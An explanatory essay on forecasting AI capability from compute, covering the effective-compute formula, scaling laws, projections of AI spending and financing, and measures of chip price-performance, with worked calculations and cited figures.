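# Forecasting AI capability from the economics of compute

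## What a compute-based forecast calculates

Compute-based forecasting estimates how capable AI systems will become, and when, from the resources used to build them. Developers train today's AI models by using computers to repeatedly adjust each model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large body of data. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which costs money. A forecaster can therefore try to estimate how much developers will spend, how much arithmetic that money will buy, and how much capability will result. The formula that combines these estimates is short, and nearly all the difficulty is in estimating the numbers that go into it.

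### The quantities and the formula

The unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A FLOP count is a total, while speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of national competition in AI, treats the total as a stock and the speed as a flow. A machine that runs at one petaFLOP per second (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) for a day performs 86,400 petaFLOP, because a day has 86,400 seconds. Writers often confuse the two. Even *GATE* (2025), a careful economic model of AI automation by the research institute Epoch AI, expands FLOP as operations "per second" in a footnote, though it counts training runs in total FLOP.

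Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so a run of that size would occupy ten thousand H100s at full speed for nearly four months.

Price-performance is the computing power a dollar buys. *GATE* prices an H100 at about $30,000, or roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP per year for each dollar. To convert this to total FLOP per dollar, the forecaster has to decide how many years the chip will be worth running. Epoch AI's 2023 interactive forecasting model tied that lifetime to the pace of hardware progress, with chips lasting about three years if they get 30% faster annually and twelve if they stop improving. An H100 that ran continuously for three years would deliver about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

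Software improves too, as researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less arithmetic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines algorithmic efficiency as performance per FLOP. Performance has no natural unit, so in practice researchers fix a level of performance and measure how far the compute needed to reach it falls. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes a halving of that compute in a year as a doubling of effective compute. Effective compute is thus the training compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with the algorithms of some base year.

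Put together:

**effective compute = dollars spent on the training run × FLOP per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency since the base year**

The first two terms give training compute, and the third converts it. Spend $100 million at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar and you get 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP; if algorithms have become three times as efficient since the base year, that is 9 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP. (A real run would get a good deal less, since chips sit idle part of the time, and buildings, networking and electricity also cost money.)

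"Dollars spent on the training run" can mean either the cost of the chip time used or the purchase price of the chips. A longer run uses more chip time, so the first meaning already accounts for the run's length, while the second requires length as a separate term. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay on an earlier forecast of this kind, uses the second, multiplying willingness to spend, the price of compute and the length of the run. Either method works, but a forecaster who takes one term from each will count run length twice or leave it out.

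The last step is to turn effective compute into a forecast of capability, which can be done in two ways. Epoch AI's 2023 model compares effective compute with a threshold T, the amount that an AI system of some specified ability would require. If I is investment, F is FLOP per dollar and A is the algorithmic gain, the forecast date is the first year in which A × I × F exceeds T. The model draws each quantity at random from a range, repeats the calculation many times and reports the share of runs that have crossed the threshold by each year. The other way is to use a function that converts effective compute into a score or a task length. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also separate the question of how much compute there will be from the question of what it will yield, and they judge the first more tractable.

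*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) stresses that effective compute, the middle term in the forecast, is defined only relative to a chosen measure of performance and is harder to measure than training compute. The estimated gain from better algorithms therefore depends on the test used. *GATE*, which uses effective compute throughout, lists among its limitations that it reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and doesn't capture how a new method may help more at one scale than at another.

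### Growth factors multiply

Forecasters mostly work with growth factors. A growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies each year, so 1.4x means 40% growth. Because effective compute is a product, its growth factor is the product of its components' growth factors. For example, if spending on the largest training run grows 2.5x a year and price-performance grows 1.4x, training compute grows 2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5x.

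The usual mistake is to add the percentages instead of multiplying the growth factors. Annual growth of 150% and 40% multiplies compute by 2.5 × 1.4, or 3.5x, but adding the percentages gives 190%, or 2.9x. The difference looks small in one year but compounds. After five years, compute has grown to about 525 times its starting level, but adding the percentages gives only about 205 times.

Much of this literature uses logarithms because they turn the multiplication of growth factors into addition. In powers of ten (orders of magnitude, or OOMs), spending that grows 2.5x a year contributes 0.40 a year and price-performance that grows 1.4x contributes 0.15. Their sum is about 0.54, or 3.5x a year, and spending supplies nearly three quarters of that sum. Doubling times are harder to combine. At these rates, spending doubles every 9 months and price-performance every 25, while their product doubles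 every 6.6 months.

Published figures roughly fit the identity. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 (0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months). It also reports that training costs grow 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49x a year, which together imply compute growth of 5.2x a year. The close match is partly luck, because the price-performance figure covers only the years since 2023.

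On those numbers, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) covers a longer history of computing. It estimates the total stock of US computing power by multiplying each year's investment by the FLOP/s a dollar bought, then allowing for depreciation. Almost all the growth in that stock comes from falling prices. The first calculation covers the largest single training runs and the second a national stock, but the contrast explains why a forecaster today needs to predict company budgets, while a forecaster in 1990 could rely mostly on predicting chip prices.

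The forecast multiplies the algorithmic term by the others. Hernandez and Brown (2020) give an early example in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to match AlexNet, the landmark image classifier of 2012, fell by a factor of 25. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. Hernandez and Brown describe this part of their paper as speculative, and I agree, because the factor of 25 comes from one image-recognition task but is applied to systems that played Go and translated text.

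Genewein and colleagues multiply annual growth factors of 1.5x for hardware, 2.5x for investment and 3x for algorithms to get 11.25x a year, which they round down to 10x. They warn that the uncertainty in each factor compounds. They also cite an estimate of 6x for algorithms, and using it instead of 3x makes the five-year total 32 times larger.

When effective compute grows quickly, even a large error in the estimated compute threshold changes the forecast date relatively little. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a threshold that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by one year, but if growth is only 1.4x a year, the same error moves it by almost seven.

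### Why compute should predict anything

That more arithmetic should make a better model, and by a predictable amount, is an empirical finding. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss fell along smooth power laws as model size, data and compute grew. The basic form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets it out, is

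L(C) = L∞ + k · C^(−α)

where C is compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and k and α are positive constants fitted to the data. Plot the loss above the floor against compute, with both axes logarithmic, and the result is close to a straight line with slope −α. The exponent is small in many language-model experiments. With α at 0.05, for illustration, ten times the compute removes only 11% of the excess loss, and halving it takes a million times the compute. This is why the subject deals in such absurd multiples.

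The pattern has held over many orders of magnitude, but *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) treats the reason for it as an open problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls it a local empirical model because the slope differs between experimental settings. The pattern also describes only loss, which customers don't pay to lower. Predicting useful ability from loss requires separate evidence.

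The historical record also links compute to capability. By Epoch AI's figures, the compute behind top language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and over those years the models went from curiosities to products. According to a 2022 Epoch AI guide, many of the methods behind deep learning were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had the compute to run them at scale. But nearly everything else in the field grew in the same period, including the number of people working in it, so the record alone cannot separate the effect of compute from the effects of these other changes. A simpler reason to start from compute is that it has a unit of measurement, unlike talent and good ideas.

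Forecasters were using compute well before anyone had measured a scaling law. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil compared the speed of computers with estimates of the brain's operations per second. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra asked instead how much compute it would take to *train* a system with brain-like abilities, and added algorithmic progress, spending and prices to say when someone could afford it. Tom Davidson then let AI systems speed up the research that improves them, and Epoch AI's *GATE* went on to let the economic returns from AI determine investment. (Cotra and Davidson both set the growth of effective compute too low, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*)

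### Compared with extending a trend

A much easier way to forecast AI is to plot the best scores on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, against time and extend the trend. The usual choice is the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that it completes at a stated success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months.

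*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts from METR's trend and lists what a simple extension of it leaves out. Limits on chips, energy and investment may slow the growth in compute and staff, which would bend the trend down. AI systems may take over more of AI research, which would bend it up. Each doubling may also become easier or harder than the one before.

An input model can take a slowdown as a question and return a number. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, do so in a few lines. They let the time horizon Y depend on effective compute alone, Y = F(A × C), with A for algorithms and C for training compute. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

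growth of Y = elasticity × (growth of C + growth of A)

where the elasticity is the percentage change in the horizon that follows a 1% change in compute. Next they assume that algorithmic progress comes from experiments, and that experiments run on compute, so that in the long run A grows in proportion to experimental compute. If experiments and training keep their shares of the total, everything on the right now moves with compute, and the growth of the horizon is a constant times the growth of compute.

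Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon, so a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months. Growth here is logarithmic, so half of 5x a year is about 2.2x. Whitfill and colleagues then apply OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033, compared with 2029 on the trend line. At 80% reliability, the delay for tasks of the same length is seven years, because that milestone comes later and more of the progress toward it falls in the period of slower growth. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative, and its baseline uses data only to 2025, so the size of the delay is more informative than either date.

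This model needs more assumptions than the trend line, which assumes only that the trend continues. It assumes that the elasticity stays where it was in 2018–2025 and that compute, rather than researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress. The second assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace with no additional hardware. Someone who thinks such a singularity likely should not use the model past the point where it would begin. The model is also fitted to the old trend, so it reproduces that trend exactly if compute keeps growing at its old rate. Its additional assumptions are useful only when the inputs stop growing at their old rates.

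Douglas and Verstyuk would object to a forecast that leaves out researchers. In their long-run data, computing power doubles about every two years, while AI papers and patents double every ten. They explain the gap with a standard economic production function, in which output depends on capital K (here, computing power) and labour L as K^α × L^(1−α). Research organisations spend about 80% of the value they create on staff, which puts α near 0.2, so doubling computing power alone raises output by only 15%. This is a reason not to assume that progress keeps pace with computing power. The objection is weaker for forecasts of capability, because patent counts are a poor measure of what a model can do, and progress on the benchmark measures in the same paper doubled every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk also assume that AI research used a constant share of all computing power,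 though they acknowledge that the share has probably risen sharply.

Extending the trend line also depends on these assumptions, even when they are unstated. METR's seven-month doubling happened while compute, staff and investment were all growing fast, and projecting it forward assumes that they will keep growing fast.

### What to fix before starting

"AI compute" can mean several quantities that grow at different rates. On Epoch AI's dashboard, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5x a year, while the training compute of frontier language models grows 5x a year. Over five years, the first grows by a factor of about 100 and the second by about 3,000. A forecast might predict the size of the largest single training run, the total stock of chips, effective compute, a benchmark score or the date of some event. Cotra's forecast was narrower than most readers remember. It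 estimated the year in which the compute to train a transformative model might become *attainable* for one project. It didn't cover whether anyone would then train the model, or whether another route would get there sooner.

A compute-based forecast needs a stated start year and end year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two figures for the growth of training compute by 2030, 125-fold and roughly 3,000-fold. They probably start from different years, since fivefold annual growth gives 125-fold over three years and about 3,100-fold over five. The growth rate also depends on the historical period used to estimate it. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about 6x a year in 2023 and 2.5x a year since. A long forecast needs limits on growth that a short one can omit. The same report estimates that the computing for a current frontier training run costs about $500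 million. If that cost grew 3.5x a year, it would exceed the world's 2023 economic output in just under ten years. Epoch AI's 2023 model therefore caps the share of world output that can be spent on a training run.

Finally, the forecaster has to decide whether the forecast is conditional. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of time horizons applies only if there is no software-only singularity. The 125-fold figure describes what is feasible given energy, chips and data, and the same report warns that companies may cut their spending sharply if revenue disappoints. A conditional forecast is acceptable, but its condition should be something that people can later check, such as a level of spending by a given year. Otherwise, a forecaster who was wrong can always claim that the condition wasn't met.

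## Forecasting spending on compute

Of the inputs that determine training compute, spending is the hardest to predict. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lets chip efficiency and the length of training runs vary by a factor of 3 to 10 in its projections to 2030. Its scenarios for investment in the largest computing cluster run from $30 billion to $1 trillion, a factor of 33. (The text gives the spread as about 300x, which doesn't match its own scenario values.)

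Forecasters project spending by extending the past trend, relying on companies' own plans, working back from expected revenue, or setting a ceiling and estimating when spending will reach it. All four methods require a clear definition of "spending", because the word is used for three quantities that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

### Three kinds of spending

The smallest measure of spending is the cost of a single training run. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimated that this cost had grown 2.4x a year since 2016. Their figure is amortised, so it counts the chip time used and not the purchase price of the chips. It also excludes staff and experiments. When Epoch AI included these for models such as GPT-4, staff made up 29–49% of the development cost and energy only 2–6%.

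Buying a cluster costs far more than the chip time for one training run. Epoch AI's middle scenario has a $200 billion cluster in 2030. If hardware loses 36% of its value a year, as the same report assumes, a hundred-day run on that cluster would use up about $23 billion of its value.

A laboratory's yearly compute bill covers experiments and serving customers as well as training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and testimony from OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A frontier training run at the $500 million mentioned earlier would be about 1% of OpenAI's bill for 2026.

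The largest quantity is industry capex, the money companies put into data centres and the equipment inside them. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, according to the technology analyst Charles Fitzgerald (*Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Only part of this buys AI chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) attributes roughly 75% of the capex of the five biggest spenders, these four and Oracle, to AI. Alphabet puts about 65% of its technical investment into servers and networking and the rest into data centres. Dividing $730 billion by the price of a chip would therefore greatly overestimate the number of chips bought. Adding the AI laboratories' computing bills to capex would count the same machines twice, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computers from the cloud companies.

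The cost of a frontier run grows 3.5x a year on Epoch AI's latest figures, OpenAI's compute bill 3x, Anthropic's 4x, and the capex of the big cloud companies about 1.7x. The two laboratories' computing power can grow faster than the world total only while others hold most of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that, their computing power can grow no faster than the world total, and sustaining 4x growth would require capex to more than double every year.

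### Extending the trend

The simplest forecast multiplies today's spending by the historical annual growth factor once for each year ahead. This needs little data and no theory of why companies spend, but the forecast depends heavily on the period used to estimate the growth factor. After five years, growth of 3.5x a year gives spending more than six times as high as growth of 2.4x a year.

Trends in AI spending have continued despite several good reasons to expect them to end. In an undated report, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, saw early signs that diminishing returns were slowing the growth of the largest training runs. CSET pointed out that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of programming problems solved from about 65% to 75%, and that a trillion dollars would raise it to only about 90%. Returns on that test did diminish, but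 spending kept growing, presumably because buyers valued the remaining improvements more than the percentages suggest.

Extrapolating a trend also ignores limits that could end it, so forecasters usually check the result against outside constraints. Epoch AI's middle scenario for 2030 originally had a cluster costing about $300 billion. Its researchers found that all the projected training runs together would need an implausible amount of electricity, so they cut the cluster to $200 billion. They also cut the high scenario from $2 trillion to $1 trillion. The $200 billion figure is usually described as the trend extrapolation, but it is partly based on a judgement about electricity supply.

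### Company guidance and plans

Large public companies tell investors how much capex to expect and revise the number every quarter. Fitzgerald's record for 2026 shows these revisions (the January figure for Microsoft is his estimate).

| Capex planned for 2026, in billions of dollars | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As of January | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | 140+ | 640+ |
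| As of July | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 | 720–745 |
| As of October | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

Companies' January guidance was too low, but it was much closer than analysts' forecasts. Wall Street's consensus for AI capex in 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). By October, companies had already spent more than $515 billion. Companies know what they have ordered, which gives them an advantage in forecasting a few months ahead.

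The revisions can also indicate what is holding spending back. Microsoft expected to invest $190 billion when Fortune (2026) reported its plans in April, and it has cut the figure twice since. The October cut followed late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply, so it would be a mistake to forecast weaker demand from the cut.

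Company guidance is vague beyond the current year. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.16 trillion. If both estimates cover the same companies, they imply spending of about 1.4 and 1.6 times the 2026 level, which is slower growth than this year's. Contracts extend further ahead than guidance. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, but these are spread over several years and include energy and inventory, so they can't be converted directly into annual capex.

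AI laboratories publish less, and their plans extend further. Successive press reports have put OpenAI's projected compute spending to 2030 at about $600 billion, then $750 billion, then $856 billion. If these are totals for the five years from 2026, and the first year is the $50 billion already mentioned, even the highest projection implies much slower growth than OpenAI's recent tripling. A total of $600 billion requires spending to grow about 1.45x a year, and $856 billion requires about 1.65x. A laboratory's long-range plan also deserves less weight than a cloud company's guidance for the same year, because it is partly meant to persuade investors and suppliers and depends on money the laboratory has yet to raise.

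### Working back from revenue

AI developers eventually have to pay for compute out of revenue, so a forecaster can project their revenue and assume that they spend some proportion of it on compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Their compute bills come to about $90 billion a year, based on OpenAI's plan for 2026 and Anthropic's third quarter at an annual rate, or about 86 cents for each dollar of revenue. If that ratio holds, doubling revenue would support about $180 billion a year of compute spending.

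The ratio is the weak point in this calculation. It is about 0.6 for Anthropic and about 1.2 for OpenAI, partly because the two companies record revenue differently. When customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own share. The ratio also changes with investors' willingness to fund losses, which they can do for years.

Revenue forecasts are hardly more reliable than spending forecasts. The two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and has grown even faster in 2026. You and Bye offer two possible explanations. One is that coding agents became good enough to be widely useful at the end of 2025. If so, growth should slow as customers finish adopting them, much as OpenAI's growth slowed after the launch of ChatGPT. The other is that each new level of ability opens a new market. They calculate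 that growth of 3x a year would make the industry as large as today's world economy in about six years, but they don't consider this a reasonable forecast. Growth may already be slowing, since combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again. The underlying reports are too rough for this to be strong evidence.

Unlike a trend line, a forecast based on revenue can give a reason for spending to slow. But it is partly circular, because revenue depends on how good the models are, which depends on earlier spending.

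### Setting a ceiling

A ceiling is an amount that spending cannot plausibly exceed. Cotra's 2020 forecast included a term called "willingness to spend", the most that a project would pay for a training run, which could grow only up to a set share of national output. A ceiling can equally be a share of a company's cash flow or the cost of all the data centres for which there will be electricity. The time left before spending reaches it is

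**years to ceiling = ln(ceiling / present spending) / ln(growth factor)**

Yahoo Finance's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026) gives total capex of $725 billion for the four large cloud companies. If the ceiling is $3.6 trillion, about 3% of world output, spending can grow by a factor of 4.97, which has a natural logarithm of 1.60. Dividing 1.60 by the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor gives the number of years until spending reaches the ceiling. If capex grows 1.77x a year, roughly its growth from 2025 to 2026, this takes 1.60/0.571 = 2.8 years. At 1.3x a year, it takes 1.60/0.262 = 6.1 years.

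Doubling the ceiling to $7.2 trillion delays the date at which growth must slow by only 1.2 years if spending grows 1.77x a year. To delay it as much as the slower growth rate does, the ceiling would have to rise to about $24 trillion, a fifth of world output. The date therefore depends more on the growth factor than on the exact ceiling, and a forecaster should spend more effort on estimating the growth factor. The ceiling matters somewhat more when growth is slow, since doubling it adds 2.6 years at 1.3x a year.

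Physical limits may apply sooner than economic ones. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI, so spending $3.6 trillion a year, or 3% of world output, would add about 95 gigawatts of capacity annually. In 2025 Epoch AI expected the world's entire stock of AI data centres to reach about 100 gigawatts by 2030. Unless that estimate was far too low, capex will have to slow before it reaches 3% of world output, or a growing share will have to go into power generation, so that each dollar buys less computing.

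The main problem with ceilings is that they are rarely fixed. Total AI capex in 2026 is approaching $1 trillion, almost 1% of world output, and no law of economics sets the limit at 1%, 3% or 10%. If AI automated much of the economy, investors might fund far more. Ceilings are still useful for testing other methods, because anyone projecting 1.77x growth into the 2030s has to explain where the money and electricity would come from.

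### Paying for the build-out

Cash flow looks like a firmer ceiling on spending, and the industry has been approaching it in 2026. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investing, was growing about 23% a year, while their capex was growing about 70%. On those trends, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though the exact quarter depends on the starting date of the fit and on seasonal swings.

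In that quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more on capex than their operations brought in. Alphabet and Meta did so earlier than their individual trends implied (early 2027 for Alphabet and the third quarter of 2027 for Meta), though Alphabet's result also included a European fine and the cost of building up inventory. Microsoft still had cash left after capex. The four companies' combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) was $62 billion over the previous twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

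All three kept building by raising outside money, as did other companies. The five companies in Epoch AI's sample issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, by LaC News24's count. Alphabet has turned to shareholders for $85 billion, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion the same way, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Once spending exceeds internal cash flow, then, companies have to persuade lenders and shareholders to fund the rest.

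Laboratories reached that point long ago. In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of computing infrastructure when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Investors committed $34.5 billion of this to a company created to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt, and if Anthropic defaults, the lenders can recover money from the machines. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips are deployed, has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. The largest part of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, and the $4.5 billion without protection pays 8.5%. Google offers similar protection on about $15 billion of loans that finance the data centres.

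Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the laboratories' growth. The deals show that a laboratory can get the use of computers worth several times its revenue. They are weaker evidence that lenders trust the laboratories themselves, because only $4.5 billion of the chip debt depended on Anthropic without a guarantor. Most of the lending relied on the credit of two suppliers, and suppliers can guarantee only a limited amount of debt before their own lenders object.

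The Information, by contrast, calls capital the primary bottleneck. It starts from an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion and a McKinsey projection that data-centre demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, and arrives at a total investment approaching $7 trillion. At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, the same capacity would cost $5.9 trillion. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Epoch AI asks whether the next round of projects can find lenders, while The Information adds up every round until 2030. Epoch AI's evidence is more relevant to a forecast of 2027. By 2029, the amounts would be large enough that a rise in interest rates or one large default could change them considerably.

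### The case that spending is a bubble

If investors are overestimating what AI will earn, spending could fall well before it reaches any of these ceilings. Capex is growing much faster than sales. Revenue at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft grew an average of 16.5% in 2025 while their capex grew 60%, and Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026) expected revenue to grow 15.5% and capex 80% in 2026. In March, S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) found that market analysts could not yet connect the investments to appreciable returns. After the third-quarter results, the four companies lost about $900 billion of market value in one day.

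Defenders of the spending reply that total revenue is the wrong comparison, because it includes shopping, advertising and office software. The businesses that sell computing are growing much faster. In the third quarter, revenue rose 103% at Google Cloud, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 39% at Amazon's cloud business. By the spring, customers had also signed contracts for more than $460 billion of future Google Cloud services, according to *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (Ehsan, 2026).

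The second part of the reply is that AI data centres are currently short of capacity. In a typical investment bubble, builders end up with too much, as railways and telephone companies have in the past. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even record capex isn't buying enough compute to meet demand. Executives would say this in any case, but prices support the claim. By May, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% in 2026, whereas a glut would have lowered it.

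Neither reply settles the matter. Some of the cloud companies' growth comes from laboratories spending investors' money, so cloud revenue is not fully independent evidence of demand from final customers. And full data centres today don't guarantee that the chips will earn back their price over a life of about six years. As a rough calculation, if 65% of $730 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027 goes into servers and networking that last six years, the companies will have to write off about $190 billion a year on those two years' purchases. If three quarters of that is for AI, the AI share is $140 billion a year, before buildings, electricity and staff. According to an Exponential View estimate that You and Bye cite, the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August, and the companies that own the servers receive only part of that.

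The spending makes sense if AI revenue keeps multiplying for a few more years, but looks very expensive if growth soon falls to the 20–30% a year typical of mature technology companies. Current revenue growth favours the first case, but it has lasted at this scale for less than a year. A forecast to 2030 should include a scenario like Epoch AI's lowest, in which developers finish the clusters already under construction and investment then stays flat. Computing power would still grow for some years, because companies would keep adding to the chips they already own, and newer chips would provide more computing power per dollar.

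## Measuring and projecting the computing power a dollar buys

A forecaster needs price-performance to convert projected spending into computing power. Two people can look up the same chip and get price-performance figures that differ several-fold, because "computing power" and "a dollar" can each mean several things.

### Defining performance and price

Chip makers advertise a peak speed, which assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy all the time. Even well-tuned workloads typically reach only 35–50% of it, and the fraction can change after the chip goes on sale. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* gives results for Nvidia's GB300 system on MLPerf, an industry benchmark. In the test that simulates live users of the DeepSeek-R1 model, the system produced 2,907 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip in one round and 8,064 in the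 next. On a different model, with all the requests available at the start, it gained only 21%. The hardware was the same in both rounds, and The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* credits software alone with doubling Nvidia's throughput. A forecaster who uses realised speed will therefore see price-performance rise without a new chip or a price cut. Including this gain in price-performance is legitimate, provided it isn't counted again in the algorithmic term.

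A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Chips can work with numbers stored in 64, 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, according to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* A trend line that starts with 16-bit speeds and ends with 4-bit speeds therefore rises fourfold from the change of format alone. "Huang's law", a popular claim about the progress of Nvidia's chips, mixes formats like this, and Del Sozzo and colleagues find that it gives nearly double the progress they measure. Gains from smaller formats can't continue for long, since 4 bits can be halved only twice more. Nvidia's top chips have also become slower since the H100 of 2022 at 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need.

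The price of computing can be what a buyer pays for a chip, what a customer pays to rent it by the hour, or what a company pays to have its own design manufactured. Rent also covers electricity, buildings and the owner's profit, and it responds quickly to shortages. When hourly prices rose 30% in early 2026, a dollar rented nearly a quarter less computing on the same chips. The purchase price is right for forecasting spending on chips, and the rental price is right for forecasting a laboratory's cloud bill.

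The last choice is whether to use the best chip on sale or the average chip bought. By Epoch AI's figures, the best chip of late 2025 gave about 2.6 times the performance per dollar of the average purchase. A forecaster who applies the best chip's figure to the whole industry's budget assumes that everyone can buy that chip.

### A series weighted by sales

Epoch AI published a series in 2026 that settles these questions in favour of peak speed, purchase price and the average chip. For each quarter Q it calculates

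**performance per dollar(Q) = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)**

where i runs over the types of chip sold in that quarter. TPP, or Total Processing Performance, is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the width of the numbers in bits. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second. At its 2025 price of $26,000, that comes to 6 × 10¹¹ per dollar. Multiplying by the width removes most of the reward for using smaller numbers, because a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as wide has the same TPP.

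The series covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, from 2023 through 2025. Over that time, performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, in constant 2025 dollars. An exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarters grows 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36–66%, and doubles every 1.7 years. Without adjusting for inflation, growth is 45% a year.

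The averages and shares in this table are calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly figures for each group of chips. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the GB200 and GB300.

| Quarter | Spending, in billions of 2025 dollars | Share spent on Blackwell | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2024 Q2 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| 2024 Q4 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
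| 2025 Q2 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q3 | 50.9 | 72% | 2.27 |
| 2025 Q4 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually while buyers switched from the H100 to Blackwell. In the last quarter of 2025, with the switch mostly complete, it rose by only 2.5%. The 49% figure therefore averages a slow period and a fast one, and growth was almost never at that rate. The figure also depends on the fitting method, since using only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. For a forecast of one or two years, I would pay more attention to when the next generation of chips ships in volume than to any of these averages.

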